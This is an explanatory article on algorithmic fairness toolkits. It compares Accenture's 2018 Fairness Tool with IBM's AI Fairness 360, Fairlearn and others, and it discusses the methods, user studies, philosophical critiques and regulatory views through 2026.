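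Bateni and colleagues recommend starting with the training data. For sensitive uses, they would rather collect more records from under-represented groups than correct the model afterwards. They would usually leave out sensitive variables and their proxies, but they reject the common practice of treating every variable strongly linked to race or sex as a proxy. They would let a lender use income, which bears directly on whether someone can repay, even where it is linked to race. They would keep postcodes out of credit models but allow them in models of flood risk. By this standard, the tool's mutual information chart can help users find variables to examine but is not enough to decide which to remove, and repairing income would be a mistake.

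They prefer to test a model's results for equal error rates, if reliable data on outcomes exist. Without such data, they would compare approval rates among people with similar relevant qualifications. A plain comparison of approval rates, the test in the tool's second step, is their last resort because even a perfect model can fail it. If a model fails a test, they want its developers to look for the cause before adjusting anything.

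Bateni and colleagues' preferred test is hard for a lender to use because a lender, like the university, sees only how the people it accepted turn out. Their second-best test compares people with similar incomes, so if past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, the test will not reveal it. They accept this limitation because they want a model to reflect people's present qualifications and would leave any compensation for past injustice to the people who use its scores.

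They also state that demanding equal outcomes always reduces accuracy, which seems to contradict Accenture's 2018 result. Their idea of a frontier, a curve showing the highest accuracy possible at each level of unfairness, helps reconcile the two. A model on the curve cannot become fairer without losing accuracy, but a poorly tuned model below it can improve on both. If the gain on the German data was real, the original model was probably below the curve.

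Opinion has since moved against their advice to leave out sensitive variables. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, call this practice largely obsolete. They also conclude that the choice of fairness measures cannot be fully standardised.

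## How it compared with IBM's AI Fairness 360 and similar tools

IBM released AI Fairness 360 in September 2018, three months after Chowdhury showed Accenture's tool in London. It is a free package of Python code for measuring and correcting bias, separate from the cloud service for business people that IBM announced the same month. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues wanted the package to bring methods from fairness research into companies and to let researchers compare those methods in a common framework (*AI Fairness 360*, 2018).

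| | Accenture's Fairness Tool | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
|---|---|---|
| First shown or released | June 2018, as a prototype | September 2018 |
| Code | Not published | Open, including for commercial use |
| Measures | Links between variables, approval rates and error rates by group | 71, including measures of accuracy |
| Correction methods | Two: repair and separate cutoffs | Nine |
| Stage of modelling | Before and after training | Before, during and after training |
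| Intended user | Data scientists, with charts for their colleagues | Data scientists and researchers, with a web demonstration for business staff |
| Who can check the results | Accenture and its clients | Anyone |

Many of IBM's 71 measures are variations on a few quantities, so the gap in the number of measures is smaller than it looks. For example, if a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, one measure gives the ratio of the two rates (0.75) and another gives the difference (15 percentage points).

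In early mock-ups of IBM's web demonstration, users picked a dataset, one or two sensitive variables and up to five measures, and even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming. In the finished version, which needs no programming, users start by picking one of three ready-made datasets. Unlike Accenture's tool, which was built for clients' own data, the demonstration could not load a company's data in 2018, so a loan manager could learn from it but not test the bank's model with it.

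### The methods they shared

IBM's "disparate impact remover" is the repair devised by Feldman and colleagues, which the Turing study group also used for what became Accenture's second step. Bellamy and colleagues confirm that IBM's version does not change the recorded outcomes. Outsiders can check this in IBM's code but cannot check what Accenture's version did.

Accenture's third step has a looser counterpart in IBM's "equalized odds post-processing", which also comes from Hardt and colleagues. In the earlier lending example, the model approved 25% of the men and 5% of the women who would default. Suppose it also approved 80% of the men and 60% of the women who would repay. IBM's method could randomly reverse the decisions for one in six of the approved men and one in six of the refused women. The false positive rate would then be about 21% for both sexes, and the true positive rate about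 67%. Accenture's separate cutoffs match only the false positive rates, but the bank doesn't have to tell a customer that he was refused a loan at random.

Bellamy and colleagues tested IBM's methods on three datasets, including the German credit data. They split each dataset at random 25 times, each time holding back 30% of the records for testing, and reported the average and spread of the results. Fairness varied much more from split to split than accuracy did, and the German results were especially unstable.

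A test set of 300 German borrowers contains about 90 bad risks. Suppose 45 of them are young and 45 are older, and the model's true false positive rate is 40% for both groups. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 percentage points or more between the groups' measured rates about a third of the time. The study group had not tested for this.

On American income data, with race as the sensitive variable, the two equalized-odds methods in IBM's package made little difference. Two methods applied before training improved fairness more, with little loss of accuracy. One of them, reweighing, changes how much each record counts. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women in a bank's records repaid. Reweighing counts each man who repaid as 0.86 of a person and each woman who repaid as 1.2, and adjusts the defaulters to match, so that the weighted repayment rate is 60% for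 both sexes. Accenture's three steps included neither of these pre-training methods. IBM's results are less informative about the repair, because Bellamy and colleagues had to prepare the data differently for it.

### Was Accenture first?

Jodie Wallis of Accenture said that no such tool was available as a service to any company. Whether she was right depends largely on what counts as a "service".

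The tool had several software predecessors. Shortly before the London showing, Axios reported that the recruiting company Pymetrics was open-sourcing Audit-AI, the program it used to check its own hiring algorithms. Audit-AI is meant for data scientists and looks for discriminatory patterns in data and predictions. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) notes that the program takes its standards from American employment regulators.

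Academics had been publishing packages since 2016. FairML, which began as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures how much each input affects a model's predictions, which is what Chowdhury and Mulani said the first step of Accenture's tool did. Fairness Comparison already included Feldman's repair, though it was meant mainly as a test bed for researchers. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, had a website where users could upload data for a bias check, but its licence prohibited commercial use.

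A bank could therefore have assembled much of the tool from published code, if it employed someone who knew the research. Accenture offered to supply consultants with that knowledge, who could help a client choose the sensitive variables, fit the program to existing systems and explain the charts to managers. In its submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Accenture similarly described its wider AI platform as a way to combine tools from many technology providers. IBM's licence would have allowed an Accenture consultant to use AI Fairness 360 on a client's project.

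An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, partly supports Wallis's claim. It found "virtually no proprietary fairness program suites" available to programmers, compared with nine open-source ones on the code-sharing site GitHub. Her claim is defensible if it means that few firms sold this kind of help, but it would mislead a buyer who took it to mean that the methods were new or unavailable elsewhere. Accenture's advantage as one of the few sellers lasted only about 14 weeks, until IBM announced its cloud service.

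Facebook launched Fairness Flow in May 2018 to assess how its own algorithms treat groups of people, according to the trade site CIO Dive. The tool was internal, so outsiders could not check the results. Google's What-If Tool, which came out a week before IBM's package, is open source and lets users explore a model without programming. Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, an open-source package that helps data scientists measure and correct unfairness and is now maintained by volunteers. Fairlearn is the closest of the three to Accenture's tool in purpose, though Accenture's secrecy about its tool was closer to Facebook's approach.

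### Why researchers wrote so little about it

The article in Communications of the ACM mentions Accenture's tool only in brackets, as something the firm was reportedly working on. Aaron Roth, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist who studies fairness, wrote the "hot and heavy" tweet that PennNETS shared, but the shared text does not evaluate Accenture's product or IBM's. The AI Now report's sentence on Accenture does not assess the tool either.

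The tool's closed code is part of the explanation. In 2021, Wong and colleagues surveyed toolkits for ethical AI and narrowed 57 candidates to 27, which did not include Accenture's tool. They dropped four candidates because they could not get enough information, for instance when a service was behind a paywall. They do not name the four, so it is unclear whether they considered Accenture's.

The lack of published results was probably a bigger obstacle to research on Accenture's tool than its closed code. Wong and colleagues included Amazon's SageMaker Clarify in their survey even though it is proprietary, and Amazon had published documentation and an example. ProPublica studied COMPAS without seeing its code by comparing people's scores with what they went on to do. Accenture could likewise have kept its code secret and published a client's error rates before and after correction. Researchers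 interested in the methods could read Feldman's and Hardt's papers or use IBM's package.

IBM gained a good deal from making its code public. Within days of the release, an outside researcher offered code for his own group's correction method. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues reported in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) that by 2022 users had made 514 copies of the code on GitHub to work on, and 1,220 people had joined its online discussion group. The toolkit's popularity gave researchers something to study, though it does not show that the toolkit makes decisions fairer.

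### What people do with fairness tools

Deng and colleagues watched people use AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. They recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit, and eleven completed the study. Each first built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary-school pupils needed extra tutoring, using about 650 real records. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits, picked one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

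Nine of them assumed that sex was a sensitive variable. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive variables, and none of the seven considered that other columns might be proxies for them. When writing code, most copied the toolkits' examples directly. Only one person tried to work out what choosing a particular measure or sensitive variable would imply.

The software also changed what people tried to predict. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, and five of them switched to predicting a class because the toolkits supported that better. Accenture's tool worked only for classification models, so it would have encouraged the same switch. If a bank classifies credit limits as "at least €5,000" or "less", and gives every woman €5,100 and every man €20,000, everyone falls into the first class and the difference disappears.

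Deng and colleagues also ran a survey in which 56 people completed at least one section. Only five of the 31 who answered a question about procedures said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution. People with a strong interest in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so ordinary companies may do worse. The interviews involved eleven newcomers working alone for an hour, so they are a poor guide to how an experienced team would behave.

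Accenture's first step could help users avoid the mistake the seven participants made, because its chart can alert them to possible proxies. The chart can do this only if the dataset includes the sensitive variable, and one participant said that Swedish datasets seldom include race. Without that variable, neither IBM's tool nor Accenture's can compare groups.

The finding about haste is more awkward for Accenture, which had promoted its tool as fast and easy to use. Deng and colleagues agree that a toolkit has to be quick to learn, but warn that making it too easy can encourage irresponsible use, so they suggest built-in warnings and checklists. A consultant working with the user could give the same warnings and ask why the bank had chosen a particular target, which is a good reason to sell the tool as a service. Accenture has not shown that its clients made better choices as a result.

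### Who does the work of fairness

Wong and colleagues examined whom the designers of 27 toolkits expected to do the work. Most of the toolkits were for technical staff. Many included advice to consult the people a system affects, but little guidance on whom to approach or how. The designers tended to assume that data scientists could change a product once they had found a problem, although in practice managers may overrule them. The study relied on the toolkits' documentation, so it does not show how people used them.

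Chowdhury had seen part of this problem in 2018, when she hoped to involve managers and other people without technical training. But Accenture described a tool for data scientists in its later flyer, which is closer to the pattern that Wong and colleagues criticise. Borrowers have no role in any of Accenture's descriptions.

The study group had gone further in its Alan Turing Institute report, suggesting that a bank could send applications from groups that have historically faced discrimination to a human reviewer as well as to the algorithm. It also asked whether a project's planners are too alike to notice what might go wrong. It said it had no time to consider who should be responsible when an algorithm discriminates, and Accenture's three steps do not address this either.

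### Measures sold as solutions

Chowdhury and Mulani opened their article with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people consider what is fair without knowing their own race or income. They asked whether AI could provide such a veil and lead to "objective and ideal outcomes".

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that most fairness research starts in the wrong place, by describing a perfectly fair world, choosing a number to measure how far a model falls short of it, and adjusting the model until the number improves. Their paper is a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment.

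One of their objections is that equal treatment can still be unjust. A judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups alike but wrongs many prisoners. Similarly, a bank that refused every loan would have a false positive rate of zero for both men and women, so it would satisfy Accenture's third step while turning away every reliable borrower.

Fazelpour and Lipton also argue that the cause of a gap, and who should correct it, cannot be determined from its size. Women may get fewer loans because the bank's staff treated them badly, or because local employers pay them less. The approval rates could be identical in both cases, but the bank's responsibility would differ. They apply the same reasoning to Chouldechova's result that some measures of fairness conflict. In their view, it shows only that one decision-maker cannot end every disparity by changing its own predictions, not that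 fairness is impossible.

Another of their examples concerns methods that require equal admission rates for men and women but forbid the model to use sex. In data on admissions to a computer science programme, such a model favoured applicants in fields that already attracted many women, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantaged women applying in fields with few women, such as machine learning. Accenture's repair and separate cutoffs avoid this problem because they use each person's group openly, but that also creates their legal risk.

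Fazelpour and Lipton criticize the market most harshly. They write that a company can go on using machine learning as before, pick a measure that its model satisfies, and "claim a certificate of fairness". Their examples are IBM's toolkit and Pymetrics, which advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on equal selection rates. They do not mention Accenture. Their criticism fits Chowdhury's remark to CRN about removing bias, but Accenture had told NIST that fairness assessments should not be used to certify a technology.

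IBM's Francesca Rossi gave a similar answer when someone suggested that the company's toolkit could encourage a checklist mentality. "There is not a moment where you check something and you're done," she said, according to Fortune (2019). Such warnings are sincere enough, but clients can still run the software once and advertise the result.

As an alternative, Fazelpour and Lipton want decision-makers to understand what caused a disparity and what an intervention would do over time. This is demanding, because a bank will rarely know either when an application arrives. Fazelpour and Lipton do accept that the measures are useful for spotting problems. The study group had already reached much the same view, writing that some unfairness requires human intervention or a change in how data are gathered, and described its work "only as an entry point" to a much larger problem. The tool's makers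 had therefore anticipated the general criticism, but their three steps contain no procedure for finding out why a gap exists.

### Fairness tools in 2025 and 2026

In July 2020, IBM transferred AI Fairness 360 to LF AI, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects. LF AI lists ten correction methods, one more than in 2018, and offers the package in R as well as Python. Much of the newer work concerns the people involved with the software. The Alan Turing Institute led one of the projects in the UK government's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), and the Open University led another, on higher education, which it described as a "socio-technical approach".

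Designers are still trying to make fairness measures understandable to people without technical training, as Chowdhury had hoped to do. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents FairAware, a dashboard developed with 15 participants to examine a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Two of its four measures compare groups and two concern individuals, including one that tests whether a suggestion would change if the candidate's sex were different. The dashboard combines the four into a single score, and users decide how much each one counts.

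Letting users set the weights gives them more say than a fixed formula would, but it makes the score easy to improve without changing the system. Suppose the four measures are 95, 95, 90 and 40. With equal weights, the overall score is 80. A user who gives the last measure no weight raises the score to 93, although candidates still receive the same suggestions.

Banks face similar choices. In the July 2026 discussion paper by Chhun, Fliche and Uri, the French supervisor ACPR offers reference points for choosing measures, thresholds and correction methods, and expects firms to adapt them to the use, the data and the level of risk. Accenture took a similar position in 2018, that the user has to decide, but a supervisor can ask a bank to justify its decision.

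The ACPR also warns that methods for assessing bias in traditional predictive models cannot be applied directly to generative AI. Calculating a false positive rate requires yes-or-no decisions and correct answers to compare them with. A chatbot that explains mortgages may encourage some customers more than others without approving or refusing a loan, so neither Accenture's third step nor its IBM counterpart could calculate a false positive rate. The ACPR adds that financial firms do not yet widely use generative AI for decisions that raise serious fairness problems.
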